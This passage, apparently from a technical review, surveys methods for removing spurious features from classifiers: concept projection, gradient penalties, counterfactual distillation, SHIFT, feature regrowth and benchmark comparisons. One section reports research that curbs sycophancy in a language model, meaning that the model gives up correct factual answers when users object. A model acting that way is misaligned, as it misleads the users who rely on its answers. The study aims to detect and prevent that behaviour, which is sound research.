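Here v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is a reference point, such as the average activation over all slides. Multiplying a vector by vvᵀ gives the part of it that lies along v. The formula replaces that part of the slide's activations with the corresponding part of the reference point, so every slide ends up with the same value along v. Delzer and Bender tested a version called P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), partly because it takes little computing.

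Suppose the layer has two units, a slide has activations a = (2, 1), the reference point is zero, and the core feature lies on the first axis.

| Colour direction v | Amount of a along v | Activations afterwards | Core value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 | (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |

Removing colour leaves the core value at 2 if colour affects only the second unit, but lowers it to 0.8 if the colour direction overlaps with the core feature.

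The overlap lowers accuracy because it brings the two classes closer together. Suppose healthy and tumour slides are 4 apart on the first axis, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. After a projection along (0, 1), they are still 4 apart, and the best cut-off classifies 97.7% of slides correctly. After a projection along (0.6, 0.8), they are only 3.2 apart, and the best cut-off classifies 94.5% correctly.

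The later layers may also need retraining. In the small network used to explain relevance propagation, the hidden units were h₁ = purple + 6 × nuclei and h₂ = purple − nuclei, and the output was h₁ + 2h₂. Purple raises both units equally, so its direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves 3.5 × nuclei in the first unit and −3.5 × nuclei in the second, so the output becomes −3.5 × nuclei. The output no longer depends on colour, but irregular nuclei now count as evidence against a tumour. New output weights would fix this, because the hidden units still carry the information about the nuclei.

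Projection can also fail completely if the engineer estimates v badly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried two estimates of v in a small network. When they projected out the weights of a linear probe for the unwanted feature, the network's accuracy did not change, and a new linear probe could still recover the feature perfectly. A linear probe could not recover the feature at all after they projected out the covariance direction instead.

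### Penalising reliance during retraining

An engineer can also retrain a network to ignore colour while still encoding it, by adding a penalty for relying on the wrong part of the input or the wrong direction in the network's activations.

Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, penalises reliance on parts of the input. As Delzer and Bender describe it, someone marks the regions that don't matter for the task, and training penalises large attribution scores there. If the attribution is a plain gradient, the loss becomes

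task loss + μ Σ_{i∈M} (∂f/∂x_i)²,

where f is the output score, M is the set of irrelevant pixels and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits a scanner mark in the corner of a slide. Like a heatmap, it can't separate stain colour from cells.

RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a concept direction instead. A simple penalty of this kind uses the sensitivity score S = ∇f(a) · v:

task loss + μ × (average of S² over the training slides).

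Squaring the score stops positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling out. In the small network, S is 3, so the penalty is 9μ. Output weights of 1 and −1 would bring the penalty to zero and make the output h₁ − h₂ = 7 × nuclei. Both hidden units would still respond to purple, but their responses would cancel at the output.

The penalty should use the gradient of the output score, not the gradient of the loss. Fel and colleagues point out that the loss gradient vanishes once a model fits its training data exactly, even if the model relies only on the spurious feature.

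#### Evidence from birds and chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested several such penalties on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. They estimated the background direction from 64 other bird images, each pasted onto both backgrounds, without using the bird labels. When they then retrained DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. The tumour laboratory could produce similar pairs of images by recolouring slides.

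When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only the layers after it, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Using the difference between average activations on the two backgrounds as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a linear probe's direction.

When the whole network trains, the penalties can have different effects. One variant penalizes the product of the sensitivity S and the activation along v. The network can lower this product by responding less to the background or by encoding less of it. In the experiment it stopped encoding the background, which removed the shortcut but also meant the researchers could no longer detect the background at that layer.

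The researchers also tried to automate the search for the spurious feature. Their model had to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In all 1,152 training images, the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and the others did not. The search had four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of a pretrained X-ray network.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate the two diagnoses.
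3. Show a language model the five X-rays on which each feature is most active, and ask it to score from 0 to 10 how spurious the feature is.
4. Use the features with a score of at least 8 to sort images into two sets, and compute the directions to penalise from the differences between the sets.

In one version, the language model's instructions did not mention drains, but it still selected some features for them among its 38, along with features for heart-monitor leads and text printed on the image. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several of the penalties matched or exceeded the balanced-data result when they covered more than one direction.

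This is promising for a laboratory that doesn't know what its model relies on, but the experiment still used drain labels. The researchers sorted 600 images in the fourth step, a set that already had equal numbers with and without drains, and they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changed the group's accuracy by four percentage points.

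### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds images to the training data instead of changing the activations or the loss. A counterfactual is an image edited slightly so that the model's answer changes. If the edit changes the answer without changing the cells in the image, the model must be relying on something else.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

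1. For each training image, an image generator searches for the smallest realistic edit that flips the model's answer.
2. A teacher compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the edit changed the core feature.
3. If it did not, the flip is false, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The engineer retrains the model on the enlarged data and repeats the process.

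The smallest edit that makes a colour-only model classify a pink slide of healthy tissue as "tumour" is to turn the slide purple. A pathologist would see that the cells are still healthy, so the laboratory would gain a correctly labelled purple healthy slide. It could do this with each of the 490 pink healthy slides, giving the minority group of purple healthy slides nearly as much variety as the majority group. The pathologist doesn't need to know machine learning, and nobody has to suspect colour in advance.

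The paper is inconsistent about what happens when the edit changes the core feature. The method described in the main text adds such images to the training data with their new label, but the pseudocode adds only the false flips.

#### The teacher and the image generator

In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. A laboratory with a biased collection would not have such data. The researchers also tried using a person, a program that checked whether the edit fell inside a marked region, and a teacher that answered at random. On Squares, every teacher improved the model except the random one, which reduced its accuracy to chance, so the improvement came from the teachers' judgements and not just from having more images. A person can judge the brightness of a square at a glance, but a pathologist would need much longer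 to compare two versions of a tissue slide.

The image generator matters just as much. The table shows average group accuracy before repair and after repair with each of four generators, when each minority group made up 1% of 1,000 images.

| Data | Before repair | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA, watermark | 51.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% |
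| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

Only SCE, which some of the same researchers had developed, helped on all three datasets. Bender and colleagues explain that other generators may fail to find an edit, produce too little variety, or favour features that cover few pixels. The last problem could explain why ACE worked for a small watermark but not for a background or a stain. An engineer should therefore look at the edits before retraining. If none changes the model's answer, or all alter the same small detail, the generator may be missing the spurious feature.

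As with recoloured slides, the network might learn to recognise traces of the editing.

The procedure can be used even when the validation set is biased. Bender and colleagues choose among retrained models by feedback accuracy, the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes to the core feature. A model that relied only on colour would score close to zero, even if its ordinary validation accuracy were high. In their examples, the smallest edits that changed a model's answer altered a watermark before the repair and the person's facial expression afterwards.

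### Removing features from a language model

An engineer can repair a text classifier by sorting through the features it uses and removing the irrelevant ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call their version of this method SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The task was to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the agreement rate was 1 and the labels could not show whether the model should use profession or gender. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M. SHIFT then had four steps:

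1. Use sparse autoencoders throughout the language model to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. The researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero by averaging the gradient at ten points between its actual value and zero.
2. Have a person read texts that strongly activate each feature, look at which words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
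3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

The search found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including many that responded to language associated with women. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and 50% would mean no relationship.

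| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features more than tripled worst-group accuracy, and retraining brought it close to the result for balanced data. The researchers used no balanced data or gender labels for SHIFT. Choosing features by their own judgement also gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the same number by measured effect on gender predictions. Removing neurons worked much less well, and the researchers could interpret hardly any of them.

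The experiment is weaker evidence about unsuspected features. The researchers set up the data themselves, so they knew before reading the features that gender was the shortcut. The model was also very small, and the autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations, and a person can't read whatever is in that remainder.

#### Faster versions

Reading features by hand is slow, so later work automates the choice of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses either a language model judge or a probe trained to predict the spurious feature. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the probe version. The probe needs gender labels, so this version loses one of SHIFT's main advantages. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with different autoencoders and chooses features by their measured effect on balanced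 data. Setting the features to zero again provides most of the improvement.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on a person to judge the features but speeds up the search for them. It trains a sparse linear classifier on the autoencoder features and ranks them by the classifier's weights. The paper reports that this method needs fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially on large models.

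### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT retrains only the classifier on top of the language model. An engineer can also remove or penalise an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, when the language model itself learns from new data. The aim is to make the model fit the new data without using that concept. Fel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Casademunt and colleagues that removes concepts in this way.

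If the engineer does this by projection, the projection normally has to stay in place after training. Weights that read the removed direction receive no gradient, so they keep their old values. Taking the projection out would let the model use the concept again through those weights.

A penalty applied during training does not need to stay in place afterwards. Fel and colleagues used one on OLMo 3, an open language model, while training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training normally makes the model more sycophantic, meaning here that it more often abandons its answer to a factual question when the user objects. The cause was hard to find in the data. A language model acting as judge labelled less than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

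The researchers instead penalised the model for letting a sycophancy direction influence its preference between the two answers. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training, and the model kept the improvement on general benchmarks. The same penalty worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Other penalties that had worked on Waterbirds failed here, so an engineer can't assume that a penalty that works for images will work for a language model.

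### Regrowth of removed features

Sycophancy could still be detected inside the penalised model, but its direction had shifted. The original direction's score for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931 (0.5 is chance), while a newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly. Such a shift can undo a repair, because a network that keeps training may rebuild the unwanted feature in directions the repair doesn't cover.

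Fel and colleagues explain this with a linear network that has two layers. The engineer removes one direction between the layers with the projection P = I − vvᵀ and holds it fixed while both layers train. The first layer's weights on the unwanted feature then change at the rate

−(Pw) × E(δx),

where w contains the second layer's weights, δ is the error on an example, x is the value of the unwanted feature and E is the average over examples. Training rebuilds the feature whenever the model's errors are correlated with it. The new copy grows along Pw, the direction in which the second layer already reads the core features.

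For the tumour slides, this pressure would be strong at first. If a colour-only model loses colour, it gives every slide a probability of 0.5. The average product of error and feature then has magnitude 0.5 for the cells and 0.5 × (2λ − 1) = 0.48 for colour. Training on the same slides would therefore push the network to relearn colour almost as strongly as to learn about the cells, and colour is easier to learn. The pressure would fade if the network learned to classify the slides by their cells.

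#### What repeated erasure did to the core feature

The researchers tested the prediction on a small network with nonlinear layers before and after the projection. Its input had seven independent features, six core and one unwanted. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with all seven and 60.8% without the unwanted one. They trained the network for 10,000 steps, projected out the unwanted feature, then trained the network for another 6,000 steps. They did this from five random starts.

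With a fixed projection, a linear probe could again read the unwanted feature perfectly by step 100, and the network was back at its best possible accuracy. The researchers then found the feature's new direction and erased that too. During the first 1,000 steps, accuracy after this second erasure was between 42% and 56%, lower than a model could achieve without the feature. The rebuilt feature shared a direction with the core features, so erasing it removed part of them as well. Later in training, a fresh erasure did less damage, leaving accuracy at 57–60%.

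When the new direction was erased every 20 steps, the network kept rebuilding the unwanted feature in a form that a linear probe could read for the first few hundred steps, then switched to a nonlinear code. By step 800, a fresh erasure barely reduced the network's accuracy, which stayed at about 79%. A linear probe now found little of the feature, but a nonlinear probe recovered it almost completely.

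The code roughly stores the product of the unwanted feature and a core feature. Suppose each can be +1 or −1. A product of +1 could mean that both are +1 or that both are −1, so the product alone gives no information about the unwanted feature. A later nonlinear layer that also receives the core feature can distinguish these cases.

When the researchers removed that later layer, the network could not read the code. Each erasure then removed more of the core features, which the repair was supposed to protect, and after about 600 steps accuracy had fallen to 50–51%, no better than guessing.

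The problem is probably less severe for the tumour laboratory than in this experiment. Here, the unwanted feature carried information about the label that the core features lacked, so rebuilding it always helped the network predict the label. In the laboratory's task, by contrast, the cells determine the diagnosis.

However, regrowth also occurred on Waterbirds, where the bird itself determines the label. With a fixed penalty, DINOv2 shifted the background to a new direction, although worst-group accuracy still improved. Re-estimating the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. With 5,000 steps between estimates, the network had time to start using the background again. Frequent re-estimation therefore helped with this penalty, even though frequent erasure had been harmful in the small network.

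A nonlinear code appeared in DINOv2 as well. The researchers applied LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept, at an intermediate layer while training the whole network. At that layer, linear probes then detected the background little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

#### Which repairs are at risk

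A spurious feature can regrow if a repair blocks a fixed direction while earlier layers continue to train. This risk applies to concept ablation during fine-tuning, RR-ClArC if the engineer never updates the direction, and projection followed by retraining the whole network.

Projection is safer with no retraining, or with retraining of only the last layer, because the earlier layers can't change. SHIFT is safer for the same reason as long as the language model stays frozen. But neither method removes existing copies of the feature in other directions, and later fine-tuning could bring the feature back.

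With a penalty on input regions, the model is less likely to relearn the spurious feature, because the gradient at a pixel includes every internal route from that pixel to the output. Counterfactual knowledge distillation reduces the incentive to use colour, because each false flip added to the training data makes colour a worse predictor of the diagnosis.

A repair can therefore fail even if the penalty is low at the end of training, because the network may still rely on colour after the original colour direction has become useless for detecting it. The laboratory should estimate the direction again and try a nonlinear probe, but the recolouring test is the most direct check because it works wherever the network stores colour.

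## Which repair raises accuracy more, and at what cost

When minority examples are very scarce, repairs guided by internal analysis tend to raise accuracy more than last-layer retraining or group DRO. The main evidence is Delzer and Bender's comparison of five repairs on the same networks. The method with the best average result failed on one set of tissue images. The less demanding repairs come much closer in accuracy once every group has dozens of examples.

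### Five repairs on the same networks

Delzer and Bender used five image datasets: Squares, Camelyon17, two based on the CelebA faces, and Follicles. In the first CelebA dataset, the task is to detect smiles and the spurious feature is watermark opacity. In the second, the task is to detect blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the sacs in which egg cells mature. The network has to tell the earliest stage from growing follicles by the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a spurious feature.

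Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions, for a total of nine variants. The symmetric version has the tumour laboratory's proportions of 490, 10, 10 and 490. In the asymmetric version, one class splits evenly, 250 to 250, and the other splits 490 to 10. This leaves one minority group, and a model that used only the spurious feature would be right 74% of the time, compared with 98% in the symmetric version. These eight variants have 800 training images each, with 8 in each minority group. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

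For each variant, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and then applied each repair to it:

- DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data.
- Group DRO trains all layers and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC projects a concept direction out of the activations.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to a concept direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images that a teacher has checked.

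All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels. Each cell in the table gives average group accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent. The last row averages the nine variants.

| Variant | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
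| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
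| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
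| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine variants and gained 19 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for DFR. Its lead was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4% against 60.5% for RR-ClArC and came first in only four variants. P-ClArC, which relies on internal analysis, did no better on this measure than group DRO, which does not.

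The Camelyon17 results matter most for the tumour laboratory. On the symmetric version, RR-ClArC raised the balanced test score from 55.3% to 81.3%. CFKD raised it to 78.7%, but the worst group scored 45.9%.

On the asymmetric version, DFR had the highest average group accuracy, at 81.8%, with P-ClArC and group DRO within a percentage point of it. With 6,800 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the three effectively tied. Group DRO had clearly the highest worst-group accuracy, at 75.6%, against 65.3% for P-ClArC and 60.5% for DFR. RR-ClArC and CFKD didn't raise average group accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender looked through the edited images and found some that changed the cells and others that changed mainly the colour, as they should. They could not work out why the method had failed.

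Averaged over the two versions of Camelyon17, a dataset of stained tissue, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% for group DRO, 64.0% for P-ClArC, 61.8% for RR-ClArC, 41.8% for DFR and 41.1% for CFKD. An engineer who chose CFKD for its overall average would therefore get the lowest worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

### How reliable the ranking is

Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per variant, so the table does not directly measure how much results vary by chance. However, they ran the four label-dependent repairs a second time with group labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. On Squares, those labels were wrong for only 3 of 1,000 images in the symmetric version and 7 in the asymmetric one, so the second run should have given nearly the same results. Instead, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy rose by 7.2 points on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC's fell by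 9.0 points on the asymmetric one.

A gap of less than about 9 points in a single row of the table could therefore be due to chance. CFKD ranked first six times, but its lead was larger than that only on symmetric Squares and symmetric Smiling. On Follicles, it led DFR by 1.2 points on a test set of only about 150 images. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because CFKD and RR-ClArC each beat group DRO in eight of the nine variants.

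#### Conditions that held back DFR and group DRO

DFR normally retrains the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender used training images instead, because setting some aside would have left fewer than 8 images in each minority group for training the starting network. In most variants, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, the network classified only 81.6% of the 372 retraining images correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points. DFR would therefore probably raise accuracy more than the table shows for a laboratory with held-out minority slides.

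Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. Engineers usually apply it from the start of training, but here it started from a network that had already memorised most of the exceptions.

The networks also started from random weights, unlike the pretrained ones in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. This probably hurt DFR most, because it depends on features the network has already learned.

The shortage of fresh minority examples explains DFR's poor result on Squares better than Delzer and Bender's suggestion that simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which DFR doesn't change. Their implementation of CFKD also retrained only the last layer, yet it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR, so the frozen layers must have contained enough information about the core feature. Much of CFKD's advantage therefore seems to come from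 the images it adds.

#### Conditions that favoured CFKD

Bender led the development of CFKD, and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper on it. That paper gives the same scores for the symmetric versions of Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17, so the two papers don't provide independent confirmation. The researchers also had CFKD settings they knew worked on similar data. But they searched much more extensively for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, because a full search for CFKD would have taken too many resources.

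The teacher gave CFKD a larger advantage. As in most of the 2025 experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and a laboratory that had such a network could use it for diagnosis instead of repairing the faulty model. The researchers intend the teacher as a stand-in for a human expert, but a pathologist might judge edited tissue less consistently. The other repairs also received a correct group label for every image. Laboratories often lack these labels, though the hospital's records would supply them for the tumour slides.

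None of the five repairs was simple recolouring, so the comparison can't show whether the tumour laboratory needs CFKD's image generator at all.

#### Too few images to choose the settings

Each minority group had only two validation images, so changing the answer for one of them moved average group accuracy by 12.5 points. This hurt the methods with many settings most. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both require choosing a layer, a type of concept direction and a class to estimate that direction from. RR-ClArC also requires a penalty strength, for which the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 10 million.

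On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best at the sixth layer, but its validation score was highest at the first. The problem was not limited to two-image groups. On Follicles, changing only the method of estimating the direction would have raised P-ClArC's test score from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse method had the higher validation score. Better validation data would probably help P-ClArC and RR-ClArC more than DFR and group DRO, which had few settings to choose. CFKD avoided the problem because the researchers selected its models by feedback accuracy instead.

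### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

SpRAy produced usable group labels for only five of the nine variants. The table shows averages over those five, again with average group accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Repair | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% / 44.0% | 65.7% / 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% / 51.2% | 70.2% / 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% / 52.0% | 74.3% / 41.1% |
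| RR-ClArC | 79.1% / 57.8% | 75.8% / 48.4% |
| CFKD, which uses no group labels | 85.0% / 64.1% | 85.0% / 64.1% |

Before repair, the networks averaged 63.7% and 22.3% accuracy on these variants, so even imperfect labels helped. Group DRO lost the least accuracy, and with SpRAy labels it matched RR-ClArC's accuracy in the worst group.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On symmetric Smiling, where SpRAy's minority labels were often wrong, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Among the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores, Delzer and Bender found one that did about as well on the test as the best model trained with true labels. RR-ClArC had therefore produced a good repair despite the wrong labels, but wrongly labelled validation images had led the researchers to choose a different model. A laboratory with time to check only a few labels should start with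 the validation set.

On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored 68.8%, lower than the unrepaired network's 72.5%. For the other four variants, the researchers could not run the label-dependent repairs with SpRAy labels.

### Results with more minority examples

Most published comparisons use data with far more minority examples. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) is typical in testing its method on six widely used datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, ColorMNIST, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, seven times as many as the minority groups in most of Delzer and Bender's variants.

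Simple methods do well on this kind of data, as Idrissi and colleagues found for balancing and Kirichenko and colleagues found for DFR. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline, though it cites evidence that exactly equal group sizes are not always best.

The same tendency appears within Delzer and Bender's comparison. On Follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images instead of 8, DFR ranked second, and it ranked first in the worst group. Follicles also has a weaker spurious correlation than the symmetric variants, so the number of images may not be the only reason.

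A better network can also raise worst-group accuracy without any repair. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives results for ordinary training on nine datasets, both with the network used in SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark suite, and with a stronger one. With the stronger network, mean worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.7%. It rose from 41.7% to 75.6% on one dataset but fell by about two points on two others. An engineer who compares a repaired new network with an unrepaired old one could easily credit the repair with a gain that came from the network. Delzer and Bender avoided this mistake by starting every repair from the same weights.

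#### Combining balance with an internal constraint

A benchmark with much larger medical datasets suggests that engineers can change both the data and what happens inside the model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used 100,014 chest X-rays, 59,756 eye scans and about 40,000 handwritten digits for training. On the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious feature was the patient's sex.

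They tested feature disentanglement, which keeps information about the core and spurious features in separate parts of the network. The network turns each image into two lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from z₁, another predicts the spurious feature from z₂, and training minimises

classification loss + μ · D(z₁, z₂),

where the classification loss is the average over the two tasks, D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network encodes sex in both lists, D is high, so training pushes it to keep that information in z₂. A simpler variant uses one list and trains the network to make the spurious feature unpredictable from it.

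D can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the two lists are statistically independent. It can also be maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two lists. Maximum mean discrepancy is less suitable in principle, because two identical lists have identical distributions and would receive no penalty even though they depend on each other completely.

The methods helped when the spurious correlation in the training data was strong. The best models combined disentanglement with oversampling of the minority groups. Müller and Berens report that this combination reduced reliance on the spurious feature more than oversampling alone and used a similar amount of compute. So an internal constraint can still help when minority data are plentiful, but it requires training images labeled for the spurious feature.

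Delzer and Bender propose using group DRO during the retraining stage of P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, a similar combination that was not tried in their comparison. The group labels would already be available.

As far as the researchers know, no earlier benchmark suite had included either CFKD or RR-ClArC. In this comparison, the simpler methods were far behind with 8 minority examples but competitive when there were 93. Nobody can say how many they need to catch up until all five repairs are tested on the same data with different numbers of minority examples.

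### Labels, expert time and computing

The repairs divide the work differently between people and computers. The table lists what each repair required in Delzer and Bender's experiments, where one pass means going through the training data once.

| Repair | Group labels | Main work for people | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | A small balanced set and the validation set | Labelling groups | A few passes over 32 images |
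| Group DRO | All training and validation images | Labelling groups | Several hundred passes, sometimes over 1,000; under two hours |
| P-ClArC | A representative sample and the validation set | Labelling groups and choosing settings | At most 25 passes; usually one to two minutes per run |
| RR-ClArC | A representative sample and the validation set | Labelling groups and choosing more settings | Sometimes over 200 passes, each 10–100% slower than usual |
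| CFKD | None | Judging edited images | The most: training an image generator and editing every image |

The time for one run understates how long P-ClArC can take. The researchers considered 13 positions in the network, two classes, two types of direction and three ways of summarising a layer's activations. Trying every combination would take 156 runs, or roughly three to five hours, which is longer than group DRO's longest run. All of these methods still need little computing, and on a dataset of 800 images, people's time will usually cost more.

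The work needed to get group labels depends on the feature. The tumour laboratory knows which hospital each slide came from, so it can label stain colour without extra work. If the feature were a tissue fold, someone would have to look at every slide. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that repairs to the data need both group labels and enough variety among the examples that remain after resampling. Labelling all 1,000 tumour slides would provide the labels but not the variety, because each minority group would still have only 10 slides.

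CFKD replaces group labels with expert judgement. Delzer and Bender generated four edits for each training and validation image, or 4,000 in all. If a pathologist spent 30 seconds on each, one round would take about 33 hours. The pathologist could judge fewer edits, but that would add fewer new examples.

Some newer methods try to avoid both expenses. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) presents NCT, which finds groups without using group labels for training. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, NCT scored slightly higher than group DRO, which used those labels. On another dataset, it did worse than methods that used group labels only for validation. These results are encouraging, but a laboratory still needs some labelled minority examples to check whether such a method has worked on its own data.

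### Has internal analysis improved leading models?

The repairs above each correct a specific fault, mostly in small networks. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has also helped make leading models more capable.

The best-known claim is about Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language-model architecture from December 2022. In a transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length n. H3 uses state space models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text, and its computation grows with n log n. Lengthening a text from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the computation for attention by 100 and H3's by about 13.

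H3's designers credited Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration. An induction head is a transformer component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Interpretability plausibly led to a better design here, but its contribution is difficult to measure because nobody knows whether the designers would have found the same architecture without that work.

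The case became part of an argument among AI safety researchers about whether to publish interpretability research. Those who urged caution said understanding a network makes it easier to improve, and that far more people work on making models capable than on making them safe. Some proposed showing the riskiest results only to a small, trusted group at first. Supporters of publication replied that capability gains had mostly come from broad ideas and trial and error. As far as they knew, no architectural improvement credited to interpretability had reached the leading models of the time. They also expected open publication to draw more researchers into safety work.

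Many on both sides thought interpretability had so far contributed little to capability, but they disagreed about how reassuring this was. Methods too weak to improve models might also be too weak to make them safe, and a method good enough for one purpose might well be good enough for the other.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, also criticizes the field's practical record. It argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads to useful decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and that too few studies compare their methods with simpler alternatives. One benchmark that did so, AxBench, found that prompting and fine-tuning often control language models better than interpretability methods do. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as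 not actionable enough.

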